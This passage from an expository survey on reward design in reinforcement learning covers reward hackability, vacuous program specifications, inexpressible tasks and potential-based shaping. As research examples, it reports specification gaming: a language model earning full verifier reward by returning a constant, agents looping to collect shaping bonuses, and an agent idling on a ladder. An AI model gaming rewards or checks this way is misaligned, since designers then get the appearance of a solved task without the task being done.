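The same thing happens to learning systems. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) tests GAIL, an imitation learning method that derives rewards by comparing the agent with an expert. These rewards vary, but their sign depends on the programmer's formula. With positive rewards, the agent failed in every environment tested and always ran until the time limit. Negative rewards worked better where completing the task was the only way to end an episode. In *GoToDoor*, an environment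 where episodes can end in several ways, they produced shorter episodes but a lower success rate than rewards that could take either sign.

Adding a separate reward for delivery fixes the problem in the corridor. With the pit next to cell 1 and a reward of −0.1 per step, any delivery bonus above 0.1 makes delivery optimal. If delivery took 20 steps, though, the bonus would have to exceed about 5.8, because the robot would incur the penalty for longer and discount the bonus more heavily. A designer must therefore know how far away the delivery point is to choose the bonus.

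### The only proxy that is safe for every purpose

The zero reward has the apparent advantage of preventing reward hacking. Reward hacking occurs when an agent increases its return under a proxy reward but does worse by the reward its designer cares about. This can't happen under the zero reward because every policy has the same proxy return.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this precise. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies that they rank in strictly opposite ways:

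J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. The rewards are unhackable if no two policies have opposite rankings under J₁ and J₂. Two policies may tie under one reward and differ under the other. All policies tie under the zero reward, so it is unhackable with respect to any reward.

Skalse and colleagues summarise their main theorem in the abstract as the claim that, over all stochastic policies, two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. "Constant" here has to mean that every policy gets the same return, a property they call trivial. The penalty of −0.1 per step in the corridor is not trivial, because it ranks delivery above waiting. The theorem also allows two non-trivial rewards to be unhackable if they are equivalent, meaning that they put all policies in the same order. Doubling every reward, for instance, gives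 an equivalent function.

There is no intermediate case because a policy's expected return is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The return is the sum of these visit counts, each multiplied by its reward. If the action probabilities can be adjusted freely, the counts can move a little in any direction that the environment permits. When the returns under two rewards increase in different directions, some small movement raises one and lowers the other, and the policies before and after it form a hackable pair. Such a movement exists unless both returns increase in the same direction, which makes the rewards equivalent, or one return doesn't increase in any direction, which makes its reward trivial.

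The corridor shows how random policies create the problem. Suppose Alice's true reward is the earlier one with a bonus of 0.05 for each step of waiting in cell 2, but the proxy rewards only delivery. The nine deterministic policies have the same values under both, except that waiting in cell 2 is worth 0.45 to Alice and 0 under the proxy. The proxy ties some policies that Alice's reward ranks differently, but it never reverses her ranking, so the pair is unhackable over these nine policies. Consider a hesitant robot that leaves cell 1 with a probability of only 0.01 at each step and then delivers promptly. Its expected return is about 0.083 under both rewards, so the proxy ranks it above the robot that waits in cell 2, while Alice's reward ranks it far below.

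A simpler argument shows that a proxy is safe for every possible true reward only if it ranks all policies equally, in which case it contains no information about the task. If a proxy R gives one policy a higher return than another, a true reward of −R ranks those two policies the other way round, so R and −R are a hackable pair. This holds even if we consider only deterministic policies. The theorem adds that, over all stochastic policies, a non-trivial proxy must order policies exactly as the true reward does to be safe for even that one true reward.

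Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for the set of policies whose proxy return is within any fixed distance ε > 0 of the best, so restricting attention to good policies does not avoid it. They also prove it for the set of nearly deterministic policies. For a finite set of policies, they find that there is always a non-trivial unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward, as in the corridor with its nine policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this finite-set result slightly by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on a single line. If they do, a reward can only rank the policies in one order, rank them in the reverse order or tie them all. The paper also derives the main theorem as a special case of a theory that covers errors in an agent's model of the environment as well as errors in its reward.

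Skalse and colleagues describe their definition of hackability as arguably too strict, because a single reversed pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if the difference is tiny or no learning algorithm would ever find those policies. They stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the related criticism that we cannot tell whether the policy that results from training is good or bad just from knowing that two rewards are hackable.

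The all-zero reward is unhackable, yet every policy is optimal under it, including the worst policy for any true reward. Unhackability guarantees that increasing the proxy return never lowers the true return, but it doesn't limit how much the true return can differ between policies with equal proxy returns. It is therefore a poor measure of whether a reward encodes a task.

A more useful guarantee has to exclude some possible true rewards. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) assumes that the true reward has a given correlation with the proxy, and trains the agent to do well under the worst true reward with that correlation. This assumption rules out the zero reward as a proxy, because a constant has no correlation with anything.

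### Specifications that every program satisfies

Software engineers face the same problem when they prove programs correct. A formal specification has a precondition P, which the input must satisfy, and a postcondition Q, which the output must satisfy. A program is correct if, whenever P holds at the start and the program finishes, Q holds at the end. As *VerusEval* (2026) points out, every program meets this standard if P is always false or Q is always true, so the proof is valid but vacuous.

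A specification that every behaviour meets, or that no behaviour can meet, becomes a trivial reward when used for training. If an agent earns 1 for meeting the specification and 0 otherwise, every policy earns 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The two specifications are logical opposites, but neither gives a reward that distinguishes between policies.

Weak specifications are more common than empty ones and fail in a similar way. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a language model that learned to write programs for a reward from an automatic verifier. For some problems the only requirement was that the result be at least 0, so the model could return a constant and collect the full reward without solving the problem. The verifier had made no error, and the paper attributes the fault to the objective the model was given.

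*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models on the reverse task, writing a specification for an existing program. The reward is 0.05 for readable output, 0.15 more if the code compiles, 0.30 more if the verifier accepts it, and up to 0.50 more for the quality of the specification. Without a safeguard, the postcondition "true" would get 0.50, because it passes everything except the quality test, while a serious attempt that compiles but fails verification would get only 0.20. *SpecRL* therefore gives obviously vacuous specifications a reward of 0.

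Their quality test measures what a specification rules out. They run the program on an input, change the output to a wrong one, and check whether the specification rejects the result. For a program that finds the largest number in a list, a specification might require only that the answer be at least as large as every element. Given the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, it would accept 100. The test is similar to Ng and Russell's remedy for the zero reward. In both cases, among rules that fit the observed behaviour, the better one more clearly excludes the alternatives.

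A high rate of successful proofs can hide how little the proofs establish. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an existing method in which a language model writes code in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. On a standard set of 164 programming problems, with ten attempts at each, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% had no postcondition. They may still be correct, and Dafny still checked other properties, such as termination. Vempaty and colleagues blame the practice of reporting a single "verified" figure, not the method, in which the model was never asked for a general postcondition.

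Part of a specification can also be vacuous while the rest still constrains the agent. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) studies agents that learn from requirements about the order of events. In one small grid, the agent must reach a goal, avoid holes and, if it steps on an activation square, visit a reset square later. Two routes reach the goal in eight moves. The first crosses the activation square and then the reset square, while the second avoids the activation square, so the reset rule never applies. Both satisfy the specification completely, but only the first is evidence that the agent can carry out a reset.

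Bacchiani also proves that removing such a rule may leave the old solutions optimal. A policy that is certain to satisfy the stricter specification is also certain to satisfy the looser one, and it earns the maximum reward under both. A designer who deletes the reset rule, retrains the agent and sees different behaviour cannot conclude that the rule caused the difference, because the two training runs may have settled on different policies that are optimal with or without the rule.

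## Tasks that no reward function can encode

For some tasks, no suitable reward function exists, so a designer who can't find one has not necessarily made a mistake. Abel and colleagues prove this with an environment of two states and two actions. Suppose a robot alternates between a left room and a right room, and in each room it either rings a bell or stays silent. Alice wants it to ring in exactly one room and doesn't mind which.

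Let x₁ and x₀ be the rewards for ringing and for silence in the left room, and y₁ and y₀ the same for the right room. The robot starts on the left. The returns of the four deterministic policies, leaving out the common factor 1/(1 − γ²), are:

| Left room / right room | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|
| ring/silent | yes | x₁ + γy₀ |
| silent/ring | yes | x₀ + γy₁ |
| ring/ring | no | x₁ + γy₁ |
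| silent/silent | no | x₀ + γy₀ |

The returns of Alice's two acceptable policies have the same sum as those of the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies can't both have higher returns than the unacceptable ones. This rules out the looser range condition as well as the strict one. If both acceptable policies are optimal, all four returns must be equal, so the only rewards that make both optimal are the all-zero reward and rewards equivalent to it. Abel and colleagues add that no change to γ or the transition probabilities would make the task expressible.

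### Optimal policies combine freely across states

Whether an action is optimal in a state depends on its immediate reward and the optimal values of the states it leads to, not on what the agent does elsewhere. So if one optimal policy rings in the left room and another rings in the right room, a policy that rings in both is optimal too.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a set of policies is the full set of optimal policies for some reward function if and only if each state can be given a non-empty list of allowed actions such that the set contains exactly the policies that take only allowed actions. Given such lists, a reward of 0 for allowed actions and −1 for all others makes exactly those policies optimal. Conversely, given a reward function, the allowed actions in each state are those with the highest optimal value.

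In the corridor, each of the two cells has seven possible lists of allowed actions, so only 7 × 7 = 49 of the 511 sets of acceptable policies meet the condition. The set containing right/right and right/stay meets it, but the set containing right/right and stay/stay does not, because any reward that made both policies optimal would also make right/stay and stay/right optimal.

One example from Skalse and Abate is the task "always go in the same direction". On a grid, four policies are acceptable, one for each direction. A reward that makes all four optimal also makes every direction optimal in every cell, so wandering aimlessly is optimal too. In their blog post, Abel and colleagues describe a robot that should go all the way round a grid, either clockwise or counterclockwise. If both directions are optimal everywhere, so is stepping back and forth between two neighbouring cells.

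Skalse and Abate's other example is "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability". If this policy is optimal, each of the three actions must be optimal, so always playing rock is optimal too. No reward of this kind can make a random policy the only optimal one.

### Why the designer can sometimes settle for less

These examples differ in how much trouble they cause. Alice can pick the policy ring/silent and give its two actions a reward of 0 and the other two −1. Every optimal policy then does her task, which is enough if the robot is sure to be optimal. The same method works whenever at least one acceptable policy is deterministic and needs no memory.

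Her reward now gives silent/ring the lowest return of the four policies, even though it is just as good as ring/silent for the task. If the bell in the left room breaks, a robot following the optimal policy will keep pressing it and stay silent in the right room.

In rock, paper, scissors, even this compromise is impossible, because some deterministic policy is always optimal and no deterministic policy is acceptable. Skalse and Abate accept that it is easy to make one chosen deterministic policy optimal. They prefer to define a task as an ordering of all policies because an agent rarely finds the optimum in a complex problem, so the reward also has to rank the policies the agent does find.

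### Testing whether a reward exists

An algorithm by Abel and colleagues takes any list of acceptable policies in a given environment and either returns a reward function that realises the task or reports that none exists. Once the algorithm calculates a policy's discounted visit counts, the rewards are the only unknowns in that policy's value.

1. List the "fringe", which consists of every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in exactly one state.
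2. Calculate the visit counts for the acceptable policies and the fringe.
3. Require all acceptable policies to have the same value, and every fringe policy to have a value at least ε lower.
4. Use a linear programme to find rewards that make ε as large as possible. If ε is above 0, return those rewards. Otherwise, no suitable reward exists.

The all-zero reward satisfies every constraint with ε = 0, so the last step requires a positive ε. In the bell task, ring/silent must beat silent/silent, so x₁ > x₀, and it must beat ring/ring, so y₀ > y₁. But the acceptable policies have equal value only if x₁ − x₀ = γ(y₁ − y₀). The left side is positive and the right side is not, so the algorithm finds no reward.

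It can ignore unacceptable policies outside the fringe because one can improve any non-optimal policy by changing its action in a single state. A chain of such improvements leads from any unacceptable policy to an optimal one. The constraints ensure that the optimal policies are acceptable, so the chain must pass through the fringe. The unacceptable policy at the start is therefore no better than some fringe policy, and every acceptable policy beats every fringe policy.

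The running time grows polynomially if rewards can be any real numbers, but Abel and colleagues prove that a version restricted to finitely many reward values is NP-hard. In practice, the larger obstacle is that Alice has to know the transition probabilities and list the acceptable policies. But people usually turn to reinforcement learning because they don't know which policy they want.

### How often random tasks are expressible

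To see whether inexpressible tasks are rare, Abel and colleagues ran the algorithm on 200 random tasks for each setting. Their standard environment had four states, three actions, γ = 0.95 and random transition probabilities, and the standard task had two acceptable policies. They varied the number of states, the number of actions, γ, the randomness of the transitions, the number of acceptable policies and how much those policies differed.

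The share of expressible tasks was below 100% in nearly every setting. It fell as the number of acceptable policies rose, and most strikingly as those policies became less alike. More tasks were expressible under the range condition than under the strict one. Abel and colleagues caution that the trends may be specific to the environments they chose.

Under the condition on allowed actions, a reward can make exactly two policies optimal only if they differ in exactly one state. With four states and three actions, each policy has 8 such partners among the other 80, so one random pair in ten qualifies. Of the roughly 2.4 × 10²⁴ possible sets of policies, only 7⁴ = 2,401 qualify, including every set that contains a single policy. The share of expressible tasks thus depends heavily on how one draws them, and nobody chooses tasks by drawing policies at random. The experiment is good evidence that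 inexpressible tasks aren't confined to contrived examples, but it doesn't measure how often a designer will want one.

A second experiment tested a reward that the algorithm had produced. The agent had to cross the textbook grid with a goal and a fire, where 35% of moves slipped sideways. The two acceptable policies were very cautious. Next to the fire, the agent chose a safe direction and relied on a slip to make progress. Over 50 runs, a standard learning algorithm quickly found one of these policies under the designed reward. Under the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour, because that reward makes other policies optimal.

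### Adding memory, and what it costs

All these impossibility results concern Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. One response is to let the reward depend on more of the past. If the state also records whether the robot rang in the previous room, Alice can give a reward of 1 whenever it does the opposite of what it did there. An optimal robot can then make either choice in the first room and alternates afterwards, which is the behaviour Alice accepts. Bowling and colleagues note that follow-up work by Abel and others resolved the two-state example by enriching the state in this way.

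The environment now has five states instead of two (the start, plus each room combined with each previous action) and 32 deterministic policies instead of four. The reward is Markov only for an agent that can observe the previous action. For a robot that sees only its current room, ringing on the right earns 1 on some visits and 0 on others, depending on what it did on the left.

For more complicated tasks, the cost can be much higher. Bowling and colleagues show that if a designer's preferences give every history h a utility u(h), one can always define the reward for the next step t as

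u(h followed by t) − u(h)

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, apart from a constant. But calculating them may require remembering all of that history. With only two actions, there are about a million possible action sequences of 20 steps.

Most tasks don't need all of this information. A reward machine is a small automaton that tracks the relevant events and gives rewards based on them. In a mining example from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), the agent earns 1 for bringing gold to a marketplace and 1.1 for bringing platinum, so the machine has to record which metal the agent collected. Classical reward machines output fixed numbers, and the paper extends them to noisy rewards.

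*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) derives the smallest memory that suffices for finite-horizon problems. Two histories can share a memory state if they end in the same physical state, the decision maker is indifferent between them under every common plan for the future, and they remain equivalent after any common next step. For the bell task, the memory needs to hold only the robot's last action. If preferences depend on the past without restriction, however, the memory grows with the length of the run.

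### The axioms behind a Markov reward

Bowling and colleagues identify the preferences for which no extra memory is needed. They start from a designer's preferences between probability distributions over finite histories, and require five axioms:

- *Completeness*: for any two distributions, she prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
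- *Independence*: mixing A and B with the same third distribution, in the same proportion, doesn't change which she prefers.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Temporal γ-indifference*: adding the same step t before A and before B multiplies the strength of her preference between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1.

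The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, and they ensure that expected utility can represent her preferences. The fifth is new. In terms of utility, it states that

u(t followed by A) − u(t followed by B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Bowling and colleagues prove that all five hold if and only if some Markov reward r and discount γ(t) satisfy u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h). They also formalised the theorem in Lean, a proof checker. The discount may differ from step to step, so the theorem does not guarantee a constant γ.

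The bell task violates the fifth axiom. After ringing on the left, Alice prefers silence on the right, but after silence on the left, she prefers ringing on the right. Multiplying a preference by a factor of 0 or more can weaken or remove it, but can't reverse it.

The axioms don't determine which goals people should have. *The syntax and semantics of goals* treats a reward function as a notation whose meaning is a preference over behaviour. It describes Bowling and colleagues' way of connecting the two as one natural choice among several.

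### Several objectives, risk and possibility

Designers often want to combine several objectives. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a combined ordering of all policies only if the combination is a weighted sum. Suppose a robot can serve one of two wards at each step, and Alice judges it by the worse-served ward. Choosing each ward with equal probability is then better than always serving the same one. But if the random policy were optimal for a single reward, always serving one ward would be optimal too, because a policy that randomises between actions is optimal only if each of those actions is optimal.

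A strict priority violates continuity. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, consider an outcome so bad that any chance of it is worse than every safe alternative. If a faster route earns 10 more but adds a 0.001 chance of disaster, the penalty for disaster must exceed 10,000. A smaller chance needs a larger penalty, so no finite penalty covers every case. The paper shows that such preferences require two-part rewards, in which the second number matters only when the first is tied. In a known environment with finitely many deterministic policies, though, a large enough penalty ranks the policies correctly.

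A budget can make preferences violate independence. Suppose the robot may use at most 10 units of energy on average. Route A uses 10 and the faster route B uses 14, so Alice prefers A. If the robot instead takes a third route half the time, and that route uses 4 units, the average falls to 7 with A and 9 with B. Both are within budget, so she prefers the mix with B.

A risk-averse agent's best action can depend on rewards it has already received. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between actions worth 0 and 1. If the chances are equal, always choosing 1 gives a total reward with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward gives a total of 1 every time. With a penalty of more than 2 per unit of variance, the second policy is better, but it requires the agent to remember its first reward.

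Skalse and Abate prove a broader limit. For γ of at least 0.5, if two rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same way, their returns differ only by a positive scale factor and a constant. So one can't write a Markov reward whose return is, for example, the logarithm of another's. The rankings must agree even on trajectories that a particular environment may make impossible. The restriction disappears in a tree-shaped environment, where only one path leads to each state.

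Researchers can often handle risk by adding a running total of past rewards to the state. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Pires, 2025) uses this technique for objectives such as the average return over the worst outcomes, and *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) extends it to more general discounting.

Objectives with different discount factors need memory too, even if one simply adds them up. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of an agent that chooses between work and play each day. Play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9.

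| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| always play | 1.00 |
| always work | 3.00 |
| play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again and ends up with the worst plan in the table. To carry out the best plan, it must remember that it has already played. Pitis shows that one extra parameter per objective is enough to fix the problem.

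Modal tasks, the last class Skalse and Abate discuss, depend on what the agent *could* do, as in "you should always be able to return to the start state". A history records only what happened, so it doesn't show whether the agent could have gone back. In any one environment, an ordinary reward can still express the task, for instance by penalising every state from which there is no way back, but the designer has to work out which states those are. No single reward expresses such a task in every environment unless the task depends on the environment only superficially. Skalse and Abate sketch an alternative in which the agent learns how easily it could return from each state and uses that estimate in its reward, but they leave building and testing it to future work.

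## Rewards that rank states sensibly and still make the wrong policy optimal

A bonus meant to help a robot learn can spoil the reward for even an easily encoded task, such as delivering a parcel. Suppose Alice keeps the reward of 1 for delivery but worries that the robot will learn slowly because it earns nothing before reaching cell 3. Cell 2 is nearer the delivery point than cell 1, so she adds a bonus of 0.2 for every step that ends in cell 2. A step now earns 0 if it ends in cell 1, 0.2 if it ends in cell 2 and 1 if it ends in cell 3, which matches how she would rank the cells.

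From cell 2, the robot can deliver at once for a return of 1. With γ = 0.9, it can also wait there for ever:

0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.81 × 0.2 + … = 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2

The only optimal policy is therefore to go to cell 2 and stay there, so the parcel never arrives. With γ = 0.5, waiting has a value of only 0.2/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4, so the robot delivers the parcel.

For a bonus b, waiting for ever is worth b/(1 − γ), which beats delivery whenever b > 1 − γ. (Waiting for a while and then delivering gives a weighted average of the two returns, so it can't beat both.) A bonus of 0.2 becomes harmful once γ passes 0.8, and at γ = 0.99 any bonus above 0.01 is too large. Long tasks need a γ close to 1, so a smaller bonus is enough to make waiting optimal in them.

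Alice scored how good it is to be in each cell, but the robot adds up the scores over time. Her scores would have worked if the robot could stay in cell 3 and earn 1 on every step, for a discounted total of 10 at γ = 0.9. However, it can deliver only once, whereas it can keep collecting scores indefinitely by waiting.

### Experts who scored the states

Booth and colleagues watched people make this mistake in their food-and-water grid, Hungry Thirsty. On each step the agent eats, drinks or moves in one of four directions, though walls block some moves. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. A good policy eats until thirst sets in, walks to the water, drinks and walks back. On a four-by-four grid, the walk from food to water takes three steps in the easiest layouts and nine in the hardest.

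The 30 participants, from four US research universities, were 17 PhD students, seven advanced undergraduates, five master's students doing research and one postdoctoral researcher. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings, while thinking aloud. The designers of the ten best agents would get an extra $10. The first twelve worked on a six-by-six grid and struggled, so Booth and colleagues gave the rest the smaller grid.

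When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the submitted rewards had an optimal policy that scored as well as the optimal policy for the task metric, but only 47% did when the two were in opposite corners.

One of the failures came from a participant known as P25, who judged that the best state was to be neither hungry nor thirsty, that the worst was to be both, and that relieving thirst mattered more than relieving hunger. P25 wrote these numbers:

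| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1.0 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1.0 |

This ranking of states is reasonable, since a thirsty agent can't eat, but the optimal policy is to stay at the water and drink forever. A rough calculation for the hardest layout shows why. A step at the water earns 0.3 and a step spent eating earns 1, so each meal gains 0.7. When thirst returns, the agent has to walk back hungry and thirsty for nine steps at −1 each, which is 11.7 worse than staying at the water. It would take about 17 meals to make up for the walk, but thirst returns after about ten steps on average.

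Most participants reasoned as P25 did. Booth and colleagues sorted their spoken remarks into themes and found that 83% weighed how good each state was (the match with the other 83% is a coincidence). Only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate or that some states get more visits than others. More may have considered this without saying so. Still, Booth and colleagues consider neglect of accumulation the main cause of the invalid rewards.

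Knowing about the problem did not always prevent it. Participant P23 remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a bad idea, because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. Yet P23's reward function gave that state a reward of 0.5. The function worked when food and water were in adjacent corners and failed when they were in opposite corners.

Although every algorithm on offer could learn from the plain reward of 1 for each step without hunger, 97% of participants shaped their reward by adding hints.

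### Tuning a reward to one learner

Booth and colleagues also surveyed 24 practitioners, and 22 of them had refined their latest reward function by trial and error. They trained an agent, looked at the result, changed the reward and trained again. The participants in the grid study did the same and tried about four reward functions each.

A reward tuned in this way may suit only the learner used for the tuning. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. The threshold for "clearly better" was low, at four more steps without hunger in an episode of 200, but some differences were far larger. With the deep learning algorithm DDQN, one participant's discarded reward produced about 28 steps without hunger per episode, while the reward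 that replaced it produced 0.2.

To see how common this is, Booth and colleagues trained agents on each of 5,196 reward functions using Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of every action in every state. They ranked the rewards by the task metric, changed one setting and ranked them again. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The comparisons between algorithms used only 107 rewards, all written by participants, because deep learning takes longer.

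| What changed | Rewards ranked | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor (0.99, 0.8 or 0.5) | 5,196 | 0.04 to 0.12 |
| Learning rate (0.25 or 0.05) | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm (four compared in pairs) | 107 | −0.08 to 0.25 |

These correlations are very low, but some of the disagreement must be noise, because each score averages only ten runs. Booth and colleagues therefore repeated the most extreme cases 1,000 times. With a reward of 0.1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise, the agent was not hungry for between 43 and 51 steps per episode at γ = 0.8, but for only between 2 and 10 at γ = 0.99.

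The results in the table's rows have different causes. Changing the discount factor can change which policy is optimal, as it did for the robot waiting in cell 2, but changing the learning rate or algorithm can't. The low correlations in the learning rate and algorithm rows therefore come from how well each learner performs with limited training. This means a reward can encode the task and still be a poor choice for a particular learner.

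One reward held up better than most when the discount factor changed. It gives −0.05 for a hungry step and 0.5 for any other, so it is the task metric multiplied by 0.55, minus a constant. Every episode lasts 200 steps, so the constant doesn't affect how policies rank. In the initial runs, this was the best reward at γ = 0.99. In the 1,000-run tests, it roughly matched the supposed winner at γ = 0.5 and beat the supposed winner at γ = 0.8. However, it lost to another reward at the higher learning rate.

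These results come from one small gridworld, and all but one of the participants were students. The task also has an agreed metric, which many real tasks lack. The study is good evidence that trained people score individual states instead of cumulative reward, but its percentages may not apply to professional engineers working on other problems.

### When a means earns reward as if it were an end

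In Hungry Thirsty, drinking is an instrumental goal because it matters only for making eating possible. Eating is the terminal goal, wanted for its own sake. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study what happens when a state's reward includes a little of the state's value as a means.

Their example has three states:

- The *common* state has a reward of 0. If the agent tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε on each step.
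- The *instrumental* state comes next and has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move on.
- The *goal* state has a large reward M. The agent always returns from there to the common state.

Marklund and colleagues score a policy by its average reward per step over an endless run, without discounting. Under the best policy, the agent always moves. It spends a fraction ε/(1 + 2ε) of its time in the goal state and the same fraction in the instrumental state, so its average reward is ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε). The worst average is −1, which the agent gets by staying in the instrumental state forever.

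Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. The best policy then earns an average reward of 0.97. The value of a state is the expected total of future rewards above that average, and the table gives it relative to the common state. The last column shows a proxy that mixes 97% true reward with 3% value.

| State | True reward | Value | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental | −1 | 97.06 | 1.94 |
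| Goal | 100 | 99.03 | 99.97 |

The proxy still gives the goal about fifty times as much reward as the instrumental state. But an agent that always moves averages 1.00 under the proxy, because it spends 98% of its time in the common state, while an agent that stays in the instrumental state averages 1.94. The optimal policy for the proxy is therefore the worst possible policy for the true reward. With these numbers, staying becomes optimal under the proxy once the share of value in the mixture, which Marklund and colleagues call β, passes about 2%.

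They prove that for any positive β, however small, there is a version of the example with a large enough M and a small enough ε that the proxy's optimal policy is the worst one. Their proof uses ε < β/3 and M > 9/β², which are stricter conditions than necessary. For a β of 3%, the second condition requires M to exceed 10,000, but the example above already fails at an M of 100.

The problem arises because the agent can't visit the highly rewarded state often but can stay as long as it likes in a state with high value but low true reward. The corridor meets both conditions, since delivery happens once and cell 2 is always available.

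A learned reward can also include value. In one common method, people compare pairs of short behaviour clips, and an algorithm looks for rewards whose totals within the clips explain the choices. But a person may prefer a clip because it ends in a promising position. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose this way and each clip shows a single step, then with enough data the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, which is a β of 100%. In the three-state example with ε = 0.01, the agent then stays in the instrumental state for any M above about 1.01.

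An agent trained on a learned reward to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* had to climb a ladder and fetch a key to finish the level. Climbing earned it a high reward, and it stayed on the top rung instead of fetching the key. Similarly, suppose a system's users want it to shut down. If it is rewarded for each step towards shutting down, it may keep taking such steps and never finish.

The theorem covers only the three-state example, so these cases are illustrations. Marklund and colleagues also expect real rewards to mix in value less neatly than their definition requires.

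### Rewarding progress instead of position

A designer can safely use extra rewards as hints if the agent loses them when it undoes its progress. In a 1998 experiment that Marklund and colleagues recount, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a learning agent for steering a bicycle closer to a goal. The agent learned to circle the goal, collecting reward on every approach without ever arriving. If moving away had subtracted as much reward as moving closer added, circling would have produced no net reward.

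Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into potential shaping, which adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) to each reward. Alice can replace her bonus with a potential of 0.2 in cell 2 and 0 elsewhere. With γ = 0.9:

| Step or policy | Bonus of 0.2 in cell 2 | Potential of 0.2 in cell 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 to cell 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 × 0.2 − 0 = 0.18 |
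| Staying in cell 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.02 |
| Cell 2 to cell 1 | 0 | 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 |
| Cell 2 to cell 3 | 1 | 1 + 0 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| Return from cell 1, delivering promptly | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Return from cell 1, waiting in cell 2 | 2 | 0 |

The robot still gets an immediate reward for reaching cell 2, but it can no longer increase its return by collecting that reward repeatedly. The two returns in the last column are the same as with the delivery reward alone.

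The shaping terms cancel as they did with the all-zero reward, so every policy loses the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. Single steps can still have positive shaping rewards, but no policy can raise its total by looping. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects the common claim that a loop generates no shaping reward.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, which *Robusta* (2021) restates. If an added reward does not have the potential form, then for some transition probabilities and some original reward, no policy that is optimal with the addition is optimal without it. Such a reward can still be harmless in a particular case, as Alice's bonus of 0.2 is in the corridor at γ = 0.5, but she can know that only by checking the case. She could add a potential-based reward safely without knowing the transitions.

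The guarantee still depends on using the agent's own γ and a potential of 0 wherever an episode ends. Suppose Alice mistakenly gave cell 3, where the episode ends, a potential of −2. No later step would cancel the resulting penalty, so prompt delivery from cell 1 would be worth 0.9 − 0.81 × 2 = −0.72, less than the 0 a robot would get by never delivering.

Some researchers deliberately break the rule that potentials must be zero at the end of an episode. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that if the only reward is for reaching a goal, shaping that follows this rule gives the same return to every finite run that misses the goal, however close it came. Its method allows non-zero potentials at the end, which gives up the guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy in exchange for a stronger effect on learning speed.

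*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a more flexible version of shaping, published by Harutyunyan and colleagues in 2015, which converts any reward into a potential that depends on the state, the action and the time. In 2022, Behboudian and colleagues showed that the conversion can change the optimal policy. Their remedy is to reduce the shaping reward gradually to zero by the end of training.

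Potential shaping can help a learner even though it leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for learners that keep a running estimate of each action's value, adding the shaping reward has the same effect on their updates as starting with estimates raised by Φ(state). Shaping therefore changes the learner's first guess about which states are promising, and experience can correct a bad guess.

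Shaping preserves the optimal policies of the designer's original reward, whether that reward is good or bad. To use shaping, she needs to have written that reward separately from her hints.

### Rewards for driving

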